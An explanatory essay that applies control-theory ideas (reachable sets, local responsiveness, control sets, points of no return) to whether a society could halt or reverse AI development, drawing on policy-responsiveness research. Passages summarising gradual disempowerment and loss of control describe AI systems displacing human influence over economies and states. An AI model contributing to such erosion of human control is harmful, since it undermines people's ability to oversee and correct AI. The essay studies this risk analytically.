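# Local responsiveness and global reachability of societal outcomes under AI

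## Treating a society as a system that people steer

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with steering things that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids and the temperature of a room. It distinguishes two properties that are often confused in political argument. Local responsiveness is how far an outcome moves, by a given date, when the preferences behind it shift a little. The reachable set is everything that some permitted course of action could bring about from the present situation by that date. A system can be highly responsive locally even if its reachable set is very small.

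In a society that uses artificial intelligence, the government might loosen or tighten the rules on AI whenever public opinion moves by a few points. A researcher who compared polls with laws would conclude that the public was steering. Yet the government might be unable to stop AI development even if nearly everyone wanted it to. The researcher's data could not rule this out, because opinion never moved that far during the period studied.

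### A heater in a cold house

Suppose the air outside is at 0°C and a house is kept at 19°C by a heater that gives at most 6,000 watts. The Open University's *Energy in buildings* defines a heat loss coefficient as the heating power divided by the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. If this house's coefficient is 250 watts per degree, holding it at 19°C takes 250 × 19 = 4,750 watts. Turning the dial up to 20°C raises this to 5,000 watts, and 21°C raises it to 5,250, both within the heater's limit. A setting of 40°C would take 10,000 watts, so the heater runs at full power and the house levels off at 6,000 ÷ 250 = 24°C, as it would at any setting above 24°C.

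Nothing is wrong with this heater. BRE's *Dwelling heat loss*, a guide from a British building-research organisation, calculates the heat a home needs on the coldest day of the year using a difference of 24.2°C between inside and outside. A heater chosen on that basis would have roughly the same limit as this one.

The example illustrates most of the terms the subject needs. The temperature of the house is its *state*, if we treat the air, walls and furniture as having a single temperature. The heat supplied is the *input*, and its maximum, 6,000 watts, is the *input limit*. The house's tendency to cool towards 0°C with the heater off is the *drift*. The *outcome* is whatever the household cares about, here the temperature at the end of some period, and the length of that period is the *horizon*.

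The horizon matters more than one might expect. If the house stores 5,000 watt-hours of heat for each degree, its temperature T changes each hour at the rate

dT/dt = (u − 250T) ÷ 5,000

where u is the heater's output in watts, anywhere from 0 to 6,000. At full power the house reaches 20°C after about four and a half hours, 21°C after ten and 22.5°C after a day. With the heater off for a day it falls to 5.7°C. So with a horizon of one day, the household can have any temperature between 5.7 and 22.5°C. With a horizon of one hour it can have only about 18.1 to 19.2°C, and even the modest request for one more degree is out of reach.

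A heater that copes on a mild day may fail in a blizzard, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), using their own thermostat example. At −10°C outside, the heater described here could warm the house to only 14°C. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If an installer has set the heater never to exceed 5,000 watts, the house will get no warmer than 20°C, although the hardware could heat it to 24°C. Constitutions and party systems impose similar limits on societies. A society's *response range* is the set of outcomes that would follow, under existing institutions, from at least one set of preferences that people might hold. It may be only a small part of the reachable set.

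### The same terms for a society

| Term | In the house | In a society |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | The setting on the dial | What people want |
| State | The temperature of the house | The facts about the society at one moment that, with later inputs, determine what can happen next: its laws, its data centres, the jobs that depend on AI |
| Collective input | Heat from the heater | What people do together to move outcomes, such as voting, legislating, buying, striking or refusing |
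| Input limit | 6,000 watts | The largest collective input that the society can bring to bear |
| Drift | Cooling towards 0°C | The way the state would change if no collective input were applied |
| Outcome | The temperature at the end of the period | The feature of the later state that people care about, such as whether companies are still training more capable models |
| Horizon | An hour or a day | The time allowed for bringing the outcome about |

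The comparison fits poorly in the row for drift, because cold air is not part of the household, whereas a society's drift consists largely of things its members do. A firm that replaces its call centre with a cheaper AI service adds to the drift, and customers who boycott the firm in response add to the collective input. The same people may do both at different times, and the difference is their purpose. Collective input is what people do together in order to move an outcome.

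Drift can also favour what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) list ways people deliberately steer an economy, including strikes, boycotts and buying in line with their values. They think these matter less than people's ordinary spending and working, which shape production without anyone setting out to steer it. Shops stock coffee because customers like it and have money to buy it, without anyone having to campaign for it. In the table's terms, much of what keeps an economy serving people is favourable drift.

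Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could reverse this drift. They argue that economies, cultures and states have broadly given people what they want because people influence them openly, through votes and purchases, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI systems come to do most of the work and thinking, both the influence and the dependence weaken together. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when companies use economic power to shape policy. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment and say it would leave humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It could happen without a sudden seizure of power or any AI system disobeying anyone, because each may do what its user asked while the incentives of society as a whole move away from human welfare.

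This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels. Direct evidence for its central step is thin because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, no one has yet seen a large economy or state that did not depend on people. They therefore call for ways to measure human influence and for research into thresholds beyond which it would be critically compromised.

It is not obvious what such a measure should track. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, restates the thesis as a claim about reach, in which the range of actions by which people can influence the systems around them narrows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone, and proposes a shorthand score for effective human agency, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). A single score would describe the heater poorly, because someone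 who tested the dial between 18 and 21°C would put the score near 1, while someone who needed 30°C for a sick relative would put it near 0.

### What it means to be in control

Most writing on AI and "loss of control" leaves control undefined, as Chin and colleagues also complain. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. Someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't control whether they win, because winning is possible but not reliable. The definition also excludes goals that break the laws of physics, since they are unattainable.

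A society can fail to meet this definition in two ways. It may be unable to settle on a goal, like a household that argues over the thermostat setting even though the heater works. Or it may settle on a goal but lack the means to achieve it. Reachability mainly concerns whether the means exist. It is a weaker condition than control, because an outcome is reachable if some permitted course of action would bring it about, even if nobody is likely to find that course or stick to it.

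Another consequence is that the set of attainable goals can change over time. Chin and colleagues observe that sending a person to the moon was unattainable for most of history but had become attainable by the middle of the twentieth century. Goals can presumably also become unattainable. A society that could have stopped a technology in one decade may find in the next that no permitted action would stop it. It might still look fully in control if judged only by the goals it can then attain, so the loss is visible only when we compare what was attainable before with what is attainable now.

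Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what counts as "plausibly attainable". That is reasonable for a framework meant to cover school teachers as well as power stations, but an argument about stopping AI would depend on what the phrase means. With the terms in the table, a claim that a goal is attainable can be made definite by specifying the present state, the input limit and the horizon.

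### Where the analogy strains

A house has one dial, usually set by one person, but Chin and colleagues write that humanity has "no defined locus of authority" and that its goals emerge from billions of people interacting through culture and markets. They think humanity can still act, and give the ozone layer as an example. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer has been gradually recovering. So a group can apply a common input without a common controller. But the input limit of a group that has to coordinate is hard to state. It may be far below what the members could do if they all acted at once, and it may change with a treaty or a dispute. The limit also differs between a national parliament, a bloc of countries and humanity as a whole, so anyone asking whether society can stop something needs to specify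 which group they mean.

The second, more serious strain on the analogy is that people's preferences are partly a product of the system they are supposed to steer, whereas a thermostat's dial stays where the householder leaves it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the platform's algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. A society whose preferences are shaped in this way could stay content while its reachable set shrank, because its members would come to want what they could still get. Comparing their preferences with outcomes would not reveal the loss.

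One can keep the analogy by treating preferences as hypothetical. The question "what would happen if nearly everyone wanted AI development stopped?" has an answer whether or not nearly everyone ever wants that. Whether the system would allow such a preference to form is a separate and important question, but it does not have to be answered first.

The third difficulty is that nobody has the equations for a society. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list three things needed to describe how a system will behave from a given moment: the values of its state variables at that moment, the inputs from then on, and the equations that relate both to the rate of change. For the house, all three fit on one line. For a society, some of the state values are known and the inputs can be assumed, but no one expects to write down the equations.

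Some limits on what a system can reach can be known without knowing its exact equations. A householder with a 6,000-watt heater can tell that 40°C is impossible by knowing only that the house loses more than 150 watts per degree, since 6,000 ÷ 150 = 40. A rough bound can settle a question about limits that a precise forecast could not. But the householder cannot infer the limit from how well the heater works between 18 and 21°C, because a 6,000-watt heater and a 12,000-watt one perform identically in that range if a thermostat controls them and the room has time to warm. Similarly, evidence about politics gathered near the status quo does not establish the limits of what a society could do, and bounds on a society are much harder to find than bounds on a heater.

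Some social theorists would reject treating a society as a system that people steer. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argued in 2025 that political systems behave like turbulent ecologies, that outsiders can only perturb them, and that controlling them is a fantasy. Watson and Brezovec recommend "attunement" instead, which means watching how a system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. A delivery company, for example, sets routes and offers bonuses without directing its drivers' every movement, and most parcels arrive. The reply seems right as far as it goes. If shaping conditions reliably leads to some outcomes and not to others, then some outcomes are within reach, whatever the activity is called. But Watson and Brezovec's warning about sudden shifts is still a reason not to be confident about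 exactly which ones.

### A halt and a reversal

The test case for these ideas is a *halt*, in which companies stop developing more capable AI models but the models already in use stay in use. Withdrawing those models is a *reversal*. The two require different inputs, because a halt acts on the companies that develop AI, whereas a reversal also takes models away from everyone who has come to depend on them. One may therefore be reachable when the other is not.

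A halt suits the purpose because it is far from present policy and the drift is, for now, away from it. It is also close to the centre of the worry about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which competing companies automate until they trade mainly with one another and no longer need people as workers or customers. People in that scenario fail to set the goal, because they never agree on when, or by how much, to slow the technology or shut it down. They might instead agree and then find that everything they could jointly do was too little or too late, which would be a failure of reach. In either case, an outside observer would see AI development continue.

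Any claim about a halt has to specify where and by when. A halt in one country is a different outcome from a halt everywhere, and a halt by next year may be unreachable even if a halt within twenty years is reachable. Whether a halt is reachable is also a separate question from whether it would be a good idea.

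## Local responsiveness: how far an outcome moves when preferences shift a little

Local responsiveness is a rate of change. To define it exactly, let F(p) be the outcome that would follow by the horizon if people held preferences p from now on, starting from the present state. If p₀ stands for the preferences they actually hold, then for a small shift Δ

local responsiveness = [F(p₀ + Δ) − F(p₀)] ÷ Δ

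As Δ shrinks towards zero, this becomes the derivative of F at p₀, which is the slope of the graph of outcomes against preferences at the society's current position.

If the household in the house held at 19°C turns the dial up by a tenth of a degree, the house warms by the same amount in under half an hour, so its local responsiveness over a one-hour horizon is 1. But if the household had set the dial to 30°C and the house had levelled off at 24°C, changing the setting to 29°C or 31°C would have no effect, so local responsiveness would be zero.

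The number also depends on the units. For a minimum wage, it can be in dollars per dollar, so 1 means the legal wage rises by a dollar when the wage people want rises by a dollar. For a legislator's vote, it is usually the percentage-point change in the chance of a yes for each extra percentage point of constituents in favour, and there is no obvious reason why 1 would be ideal.

Local responsiveness is defined by what would happen if preferences were different and nothing else was. Nobody can run that experiment on a country, so researchers compare places or years in which preferences happen to differ, and then have to rule out other explanations for what they find.

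### The choice of outcome

Suppose half the public wants slower AI development, and AI capability is rising by 10 points a year on some agreed scale. Each additional percentage point of the public who want slower development lowers the annual rise by 0.05 points, which lowers capability after five years by 0.25 points. A researcher who chose capability after five years as the outcome would find that society responds to public preferences.

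Another researcher might ask whether capability will be higher in five years than today. It will be, whether 50%, 51% or 100% of the public is opposed. Even at 100%, capability rises by 7.5 points a year. In this invented society, opinion affects how fast capability rises but not whether it rises. Both researchers would be right, but a newspaper that reported only the first researcher's result would mislead its readers about what the public could do.

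Local responsiveness is also harder to interpret for yes-or-no outcomes. If a law needs more than 50% in a referendum and has 40%, a rise to 41% changes nothing, so local responsiveness is zero. But the law is still within reach, because a rise to 51% would pass it. A local responsiveness of zero can therefore mean either that an outcome is impossible or that it requires a larger shift in preferences. A halt by companies to developing more capable AI is also a yes-or-no outcome. Its local responsiveness is presumably close to zero in most countries today, but we can't tell from this whether a halt is possible.

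### Estimates from polls and laws

Political scientists usually estimate responsiveness by fitting a straight line:

policy = α + β × preferences + error

The slope, β, estimates responsiveness. The constant, α, captures how far policy sits above or below what people want for reasons unrelated to differences in opinion. The error term covers everything else that affects policy.

One way to fit the line is to compare places. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public support for 39 policies in each US state and compared it with state law. States were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it. Yet policy matched the majority's preference only about half the time, and even large supermajorities got the policy they wanted less than 60% of the time. These findings are compatible because if states tended to adopt a policy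 only once about 70% of residents supported it, adoption would rise steeply with support, but majorities of 50 to 70% in favor would still not get the policy.

Another way to measure local responsiveness is to compare proposals. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reanalysed 1,779 proposed changes to US national policy that the political scientist Martin Gilens had assembled from surveys between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens recorded how many people supported it and whether it took effect within a four-year horizon. Enns estimated that the odds of adoption were about 19 times as high for the most popular proposal as for the least popular, if interest groups took the same position on both. Interest groups mattered to a similar extent.

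Gilens had drawn a much bleaker conclusion from the same collection, that policy was almost unrelated to what poor and middle-income Americans wanted when the affluent wanted something else. Enns attributes this to the choice of cases. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens kept only the 723 proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Among these, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support. Because of how the cases were selected, these proposals also tended to have less support among the poor. Pooling them with the rest therefore puts many successful proposals at the low end of poor people's support and many failures at the high end, which flattens the line relating their support to passage.

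The difference in pass rates has a large effect on the estimated slopes. Gilens's method gives a slope of 0.02 for people at the 10th percentile of income and 0.46 for those at the 90th, on a log-odds scale. When Enns allowed for the difference, the slopes became 0.33 and 0.31. He also simulated a country in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method still gave slopes of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent.

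Enns's results support the claim that proposals more popular with the public as a whole are more likely to become policy, but they leave open whether support from the rich, the poor, or both makes the difference. The two groups' preferences are so closely correlated that when he simulated a country that followed only one group, the corrected method attributed influence to both. Enns therefore does not conclude that rich and poor count equally.

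### How fast policy follows opinion

Comparing places at a single moment cannot show how long policy takes to respond to preferences. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2017) followed the American states from 1936 to 2014. They found that the liberalism of a state's public predicted later changes in the liberalism of its policies, on economic issues and especially on social ones. Because the policy changes came later, it is harder to argue that policy had simply shaped opinion, although something else, such as a recession, could have moved both.

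They describe the response as gradual, with large shifts in policy coming from small adjustments that accumulated over many years. Suppose, for illustration, that public opinion in a state shifts permanently, and that each year policy closes 5% of the remaining distance to the level the public now prefers. Policy will have moved 5% of the way after one year, 40% after ten and 79% after thirty. The state's local responsiveness would then be 0.05, 0.40 or 0.79 depending on the horizon, so the figure means little unless the horizon is given with it.

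In Caughey and Warshaw's study, much of the policy response to voters apparently came from politicians already in office who adapted, and party control seemed to account for only a fraction of it. Responsiveness increased over the period, and it did not seem to depend on whether a state had direct democracy or on its campaign finance rules.

### Movement in the same direction is not agreement

Responsiveness is whether policy moves when people change their minds, while *congruence* is whether the outcome matches what the majority wants. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, uses the minimum wage to show why these are different things, although writers on representation often treat them as two measures of the same thing.

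Two states, A and B, both start with a minimum wage of $11. People in A want $10 and people in B want $8. Then the wage people want rises by a dollar in both states. State A keeps its minimum wage at $11, and state B raises its to $12.

| | Wage people want, before and after | Legal wage, before and after | Responsiveness | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | $10, then $11 | $11, then $11 | 0 | $0 |
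| State B | $8, then $9 | $11, then $12 | 1 | $3 |

Anyone who judged the two states by responsiveness alone would wrongly conclude that B represented its people better at the end. B's government tracked its public perfectly but remained exactly as far from what people wanted as before, while A's ignored its public and ended up giving people what they wanted. A's result was arguably luck, and it would not last if opinion moved again.

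If the line is policy = α + β × preferences, the gap between policy and preferences is α + (β − 1) × preferences. When the slope β is exactly 1, the second term is zero and the gap is α, which can be any size. B's wage moves dollar for dollar with the wage people want but is always $3 higher, so its α is 3.

Actual minimum wages behave a little like state B's, though the error is usually in the other direction. Most polls ask whether people support a policy, not how much of it they want, so researchers often cannot measure the gap between preference and policy. Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019), in *Responsiveness without Representation*, avoided this problem by estimating the minimum wage, in dollars, that people in each state preferred and comparing it with the legal one. Simonovits and Bor (2023), in *Stability and change in the opinion–policy relationship*, extended the work to 2014,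 2016, 2019 and 2021, a period in which Americans came to want markedly higher minimum wages. On average, legal minimum wages closely tracked this rise, and the gap stayed about the same size.

The average combines two different groups of states. In many, the legal wage rose by less than preferences did, and the gap between them widened. In others, it rose by more, which closed an initial gap. The slope above 1 in those states therefore brought policy into line with opinion, even though it looks like overreaction.

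The same distinction may explain why two findings about direct democracy seem to conflict. *Responsiveness without Representation* reports that the gap between preferred and actual minimum wages is much smaller in states where citizens can vote on laws directly, but Caughey and Warshaw found no sign that direct democracy makes policy more responsive. Both findings can be true if ballot measures shift the level of policy without changing how strongly it follows opinion. The comparison is only suggestive, because one result concerns a single policy and the other a broad index of policies.

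### A test on 4,192 votes

Matsusaka's examples show that responsiveness and congruence can diverge, but not how often. To find out, he needed laws that both legislators and their constituents had voted on. In 23 US states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka found 33 such laws in ten states for which he could match each legislator's vote to the referendum result in that legislator's district. Their subjects include same-sex marriage, cash bail and the use of aeroplanes to hunt wolves in Alaska. Voters kept 18 of the laws and repealed 15.

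Of the 4,192 votes that legislators cast, 66% agreed with the majority in their district, compared with 50% under random voting. Responsiveness was 1.08, meaning that a legislator was 1.08 percentage points more likely to vote yes for each extra percentage point of constituents in favour. The legislature did moderately well on both measures.

Matsusaka then calculated responsiveness and congruence separately for each law in each chamber, which gave 66 pairs of figures. The two measures did not rise together, and responsiveness accounted for less than 1% of the variation in congruence (R² = 0.006). North Dakota's senate had the highest slope, 6.71, on a 2015 law, but only 35.6% of its votes agreed with the district majority. California's senate had the lowest slope, −5.88, on a 1998 law, and 75% of its votes agreed with the district majority.

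The slope can be negative even when agreement is 75%. This can happen when nearly every district favours a law and most legislators vote for it, but the few who vote against it represent the districts that favour it most.

Matsusaka also estimated slopes for groups of votes that political scientists have reason to think might differ. These slopes are higher than the overall slope of 1.08 because he compared legislators only with others in the same chamber who voted on the same law, so they should be compared with one another and not with the overall slope.

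| Votes compared | Congruence | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that voters kept / laws they repealed | 79.6% / 48.8% | 2.69 / 3.20 |
| Lower chambers / upper chambers | 66.3% / 66.4% | 2.93 / 2.66 |
| Close votes in the legislature / lopsided votes | 68.8% / 65.7% | 3.20 / 2.72 |
| Districts with close elections / safe districts | 60.4% / 67.7% | 2.80 / 2.82 |
| Laws of 1998–2010 / laws of 2011–2020 | 63.9% / 69.0% | 2.68 / 2.95 |

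The top row is the strongest evidence against using one measure as a substitute for the other. As one would expect, legislators agreed with their constituents far more often on the laws that voters later kept, but the slope was steeper on the laws that voters rejected. These differences point in opposite directions, and both are statistically significant. For close versus lopsided votes, only the difference in slopes is significant, and for close versus safe districts, only the difference in congruence is. The other two comparisons show no significant difference on either measure.

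These laws are unusual because someone disliked each of them enough to organise a petition. Matsusaka's companion article on the same votes, *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, suggests that 66% is therefore probably a lower bound for legislation in general. The referendums also came after the legislators had voted, and the campaigns may have changed some minds in between. Neither point justifies using responsiveness as a substitute for congruence, because both measures use the same votes and referendum results.

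In the companion article, when a legislator's own ideology conflicted with the view of the district's majority, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Matsusaka found little sign that the prospect of re-election changed this, and concludes that elections represent people mainly by selecting legislators who already share their views. If so, much of the slope across districts reflects past elections, and a district whose opinion shifted next month might see no change in its legislator's votes until it elected someone else. This seems to conflict with Caughey and Warshaw's finding that incumbents adapt. Perhaps politicians adjust policy in general over decades but keep their positions on contested votes, though neither study tests that.

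Matsusaka accepts that responsiveness may be the right thing to measure in studies of how policy adjusts over time, as long as researchers don't treat it as a measure of whether people get what they want.

### Opinion far from where it has been

A slope is a poor guide to whether people *could* get what they want. Matsusaka's overall line rises 1.08 points per percentage point of support, so moving a district from no support to complete support would raise the chance of a yes vote by 108 points, which is impossible. The true relationship must bend somewhere. It might level off at 100%, or well below that because party leaders or donors will not allow more. Data from the middle of the range cannot show where it levels off.

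Over the eight decades Caughey and Warshaw studied, state policy moved a long way, but in small steps and alongside opinion that was also changing slowly. Their estimates therefore describe how a state responds to gradual changes in opinion, and the response to a sudden swing of 40 points might be quite different. It could be weaker if institutions resist, or stronger, since some policies stay the same for decades and then change abruptly, which a slope fitted to the years of little change would miss.

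Support can also be high when collective input is small. Lax and Phillips found that policies backed by large supermajorities often failed, but they measured opinion, and someone who tells a pollster that they favour a policy may never vote on it, campaign for it or strike over it. If 80% of people mildly prefer a policy and almost nobody works for it, its failure shows that existing institutions do not reliably turn that sort of preference into law, but not what would happen if the same 80% did everything they could.

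A lack of congruence does not prove that an outcome lies outside the reachable set. Many of the policies that majorities failed to get in one state were already law in others with broadly similar constitutions, courts and budgets. More direct evidence comes from the 15 laws in Matsusaka's sample that voters repealed. Fewer than half of legislators' votes on these laws agreed with their districts, but voters still got the outcome they wanted because they had another way to act.

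A neighbour's policy is not conclusive evidence that a place could adopt the same one. Some US states forbid their cities to set a minimum wage, so a city there cannot copy one from a similar city across the state line. Researchers have to check that both places have the same powers, and with fifty states they can often do so. For an outcome that has to hold everywhere at once, such as a worldwide halt to AI development, they have no second case to compare.

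## Reachable outcomes: what could be brought about, by when and by whom

To find out what a society could do, we have to start from the actions open to it, regardless of what its members currently want, and work out where each would lead.

Suppose the state x changes at a rate that depends on the state itself and on the collective input u:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

With u at zero, this is the drift. The input can vary over time but never exceeds the input limit. Colonius and Kliemann (1997), in *On the global controllability structure of nonlinear systems*, define the reachable set from x up to time T as every state to which some permitted schedule of inputs leads by then:

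R(x, T) = { y : some permitted u leads from x to y in a time t ≤ T }

For the house held at 19°C, R is the range from 5.7 to 22.5°C over a horizon of one day. Outcomes are features of states, so an outcome is reachable if at least one state in R has it. Many futures, with different laws and economies, would count as a halt to AI development, and a halt is reachable if at least one of them is in R.

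Whether an outcome is reachable can depend on which routes count as "permitted". *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) includes in its version of the definition an optional constraint that the route may not leave a chosen set of states. If the only route to a halt led through a war, two people who agreed on every fact would still disagree about whether the halt was reachable if one accepted that route and the other ruled it out.

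### By a date and on a date

Under the definition above, an outcome counts if it occurs at any moment up to the horizon, even if it doesn't last. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, distinguish this from being in the target state exactly when the horizon ends. If every company stopped training more capable models for a month next year and then resumed, a halt would have occurred within five years, though one might not be in effect when the five years end.

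A longer horizon can only add to the outcomes a society can reach at some point within it, since any route that takes one year also fits into two. But it does not always add to the outcomes the society can have at the end of it. If the house is at 26°C after a heatwave when the weather suddenly turns freezing, and the heater can sustain only 24°C, the house will cool whatever the household does. It can be at 25.5°C an hour later but not the next day.

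### The last moment to act

We can also work backwards from a target outcome and ask which states could still lead to it. Colonius and Kliemann call these the states controllable to the target, while Kittel and colleagues call them its capture basin. To reach 21°C within a day, the household can start from any temperature down to about 14°C. To reach 21°C within an hour, the household has to start between about 20.8 and 22.1°C.

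This gives an exact meaning to *point of no return*. Suppose a house at 19°C has to reach 21°C by 8 p.m., when guests arrive. Warming it takes a little over ten hours at full power, so the household has to start by about 9.45 a.m. If the house is still at 19°C at 10 a.m., turning up the dial will still make the rooms warmer, but 21°C by 8 p.m. is no longer in the reachable set.

If the deadline is T, the point of no return on a given path is the last time t at which the target can still be reached from the current state in the remaining time, T − t. This time depends on the path, so a household that had kept the house at 20°C could have waited until about 2.15 p.m. Preparation can therefore delay the point of no return, even if it does not bring about the outcome. When there is no deadline, the point of no return is the last state from which the target can still be reached, however long it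 takes.

### No way back

*Local controllability does imply global controllability* (Boscain, Cannarsa and colleagues, 2023) points out that reachability "is not a symmetric property". A system that can get from A to B may not be able to get back. Sometimes both directions are possible, but one takes longer. With the heater off, the house cools from 19 to 18°C in just over an hour, but warming it back to 19°C takes more than three and a half hours at full power. With a horizon of two hours, the household can therefore cool the house from 19 to 18°C but can't warm it from 18 to 19°C.

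Other changes cannot be reversed. The house that was at 26°C after the heatwave can cool to 22°C but cannot return to 26°C while the weather stays freezing. A company can publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, in an afternoon. Once thousands of strangers have copied them, the company has no practical way to recover every copy.

### Regions with one-way passages between them

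An unlimited heater could bring the house to any temperature above freezing. With limited inputs, Colonius and Kliemann write, complete controllability is "a rather rare event" in nonlinear systems, where effects are not proportional to causes. They therefore look for the parts of the state space where it does hold, which they call *control sets*. From any state in a control set, some permitted schedule of inputs leads to, or arbitrarily close to, any other state in the set, and no larger set containing it has this property. The definition includes getting arbitrarily close because a system may approach a state for ever without reaching it, as the house on full power approaches 24°C.

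Suppose AI does some share of a country's office work. When few firms use AI, the ones using it struggle to find suppliers and trained staff, so the share drifts down towards 10%. When most firms use it, the ones without it lose customers, so the share drifts up towards 90%. At 50% the two tendencies balance. Between 10% and 90%, the drift is strongest at around 30% and 70%, where it reaches 4 percentage points a year. The country can use laws and campaigns to change this drift by up to 2 points a year in either direction.

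The country can hold the share steady only where the drift is no stronger than 2 points a year. Let us say that this is true from 5 to 15%, from 45 to 55% and from 85 to 95%. These ranges are the control sets, and the arrows show the possible journeys between them:

**5–15% ← 45–55% → 85–95%**

A country at 50% can move freely between 45 and 55%, or let the share go in either direction. But at 60%, where the drift is about 3 points a year, the share rises by a point a year even if the country opposes it as hard as it can. The share will end up at around 85% or higher and will not come back. For a country that wants to stay near 50%, 55% is a point of no return. Later, at 90%, its voters could still move the share up or down by a few points, and someone who studied only those years would find the country responsive.

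Colonius and Kliemann find in *Feedback Stabilization of One Dimensional Systems Near Bifurcation Points* that the control sets of a system with a single state variable are exactly such ranges of states that some constant input can hold steady. They also show that separate control sets can merge when the input limit rises. In the example, a country that could add or subtract 5 points a year could overcome the drift everywhere, so the three ranges and the gaps between them would become one region. If the limit later fell to 2 points, the region would split into three, even though the drift had not changed. People in a country at 90% might not notice, because they could still make the small adjustments they were used to.

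A country can move between two control sets in at most one direction. If it could go from one to the other and back, it could get from any state in either to any state in the other, and the two would be a single control set. For the same reason, the arrows between control sets never form a loop. Some control sets, such as the two outer ones here, have no exit. Colonius and Kliemann compare these to sinks because nearly all paths eventually end up in one.

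Doctors treating advanced cancer face a problem with the same structure. In *Controllability in a class of cancer therapy models with co-evolving resistance*, Thomsen and Dubbeldam (2025) model the number of cancer cells and their average resistance to a drug. The input is the dose, limited to the most a patient can tolerate. A dose kills cells but favours the resistant ones. For patients whom no schedule of doses would cure, they find regions that the disease cannot leave under any schedule, and others that it can leave but not re-enter.

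In one version of Thomsen and Dubbeldam's cancer model, resistance stays low and manageable as long as doses are moderate. A high enough dose destroys this low-resistance equilibrium, and resistance then keeps rising even after treatment stops. Pushing as hard as possible can therefore cause an irreversible change. The model has only two variables, and they warn that models this simple have limited accuracy, but the mechanism does not depend on the details of cancer. A harsh policy could likewise change a society irreversibly if it destroyed the support or institutions that a milder policy relied on.

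### What management can still achieve

Control sets show which states a society can reach, but not whether those states are desirable. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, divide all states into desirable and undesirable ones, and classify each state by what people could still achieve from it. They study the Earth's climate and ecosystems together with the societies that live in them. They picture humanity in a boat on a river that flows through sunny and dark country. Floating with the current corresponds to drift, and rowing, which they call management, corresponds to collective input.

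| Region | What people can still achieve by rowing |
|---|---|
| Upstream | Reach a place where they can stop rowing and remain in the sun for ever |
| Downstream | Reach a place where they can remain in the sun for ever, but only if they keep rowing |
| Eddies | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay there |
| Abysses | At most, spend some time in the sun before ending up in the dark for good |
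| Trenches | Never reach the sun again |

A boat can move down this list but never up. The border between upstream and downstream matters most for policy, because someone who has crossed it may see no difference for a long time. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world" in which people control nature down to the smallest detail. Life there may remain good indefinitely, but people can never stop managing nature, because the ecosystems that once sustained themselves have changed irreversibly.

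Heitzig and colleagues raise the same issue about energy policy, asking how long governments could wait before only permanent regulation would work. Earlier regulation might transform the economy so thoroughly that governments could later remove the regulation. One could ask the same about AI, since a halt that would eventually hold without enforcement is a different target from one that governments would have to enforce forever.

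In some situations, which Heitzig and colleagues call lakes, people can either maintain good conditions through constant effort or pass through bad conditions to reach permanent safety. One possible example is a move to a carbon-free economy that temporarily makes poorer countries worse off. Kittel and colleagues add that in some lakes, people can delay the choice only for a while before the system's own dynamics eventually settle the outcome.

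Nobody could draw such a chart for a real society. Heitzig and colleagues chose their worked examples for simplicity rather than realism, and Bansal and colleagues note that the standard computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable can take 100 values, three variables give a million states to check and ten give 100 billion billion. The chart also depends on where people draw the line between sun and dark, so those with different ideas of a good society would place the same society in different regions.

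### Wanting an outcome and having a plan for it

So far, the inputs could be anything within the limit. In practice, institutions turn what people want into action in a particular way. We can write this as a rule k that takes the state and people's preferences p and produces an input:

u = k(x, p)

The *response range* is the set of outcomes this rule leads to as p runs through all the preferences people might hold. It lies inside the reachable set because the rule produces only permitted inputs. But it may be much smaller, since the rule may never produce most of the schedules people could follow.

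In a hypothetical case, two countries, A and B, are developing more capable AI. Each January, their governments decide at the same moment whether to stop for the year. Each government stops if most of its people want a halt and the other country was stopped the year before. Last year, both countries were developing AI.

Even if everyone in both countries wants a halt, neither will stop in any year, because the other was running the year before. No combination of preferences changes this, so the response range contains only one outcome, in which both countries carry on, and local responsiveness is zero. An observer could therefore be wrong to conclude from the countries' behavior that people don't want a halt or that a halt is impossible.

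If both governments agreed to set the rule aside for one January and stop together, each would see the following year that the other had stopped. The ordinary rule would then keep both stopped as long as most people still wanted a halt. A halt is therefore in the reachable set, and one coordinated decision is enough to bring it about.

Country A can also do this alone if it has two years. Suppose A stops this year regardless of the rule, and B carries on. Next January, B will stop because A was stopped the year before. If A stays stopped for that second year too, both countries will be stopped at once, and the rule will keep them that way. One year would not be enough, because if A went back to the rule next January, it would restart in response to B having run the year before, and the two countries would take turns stopping forever.

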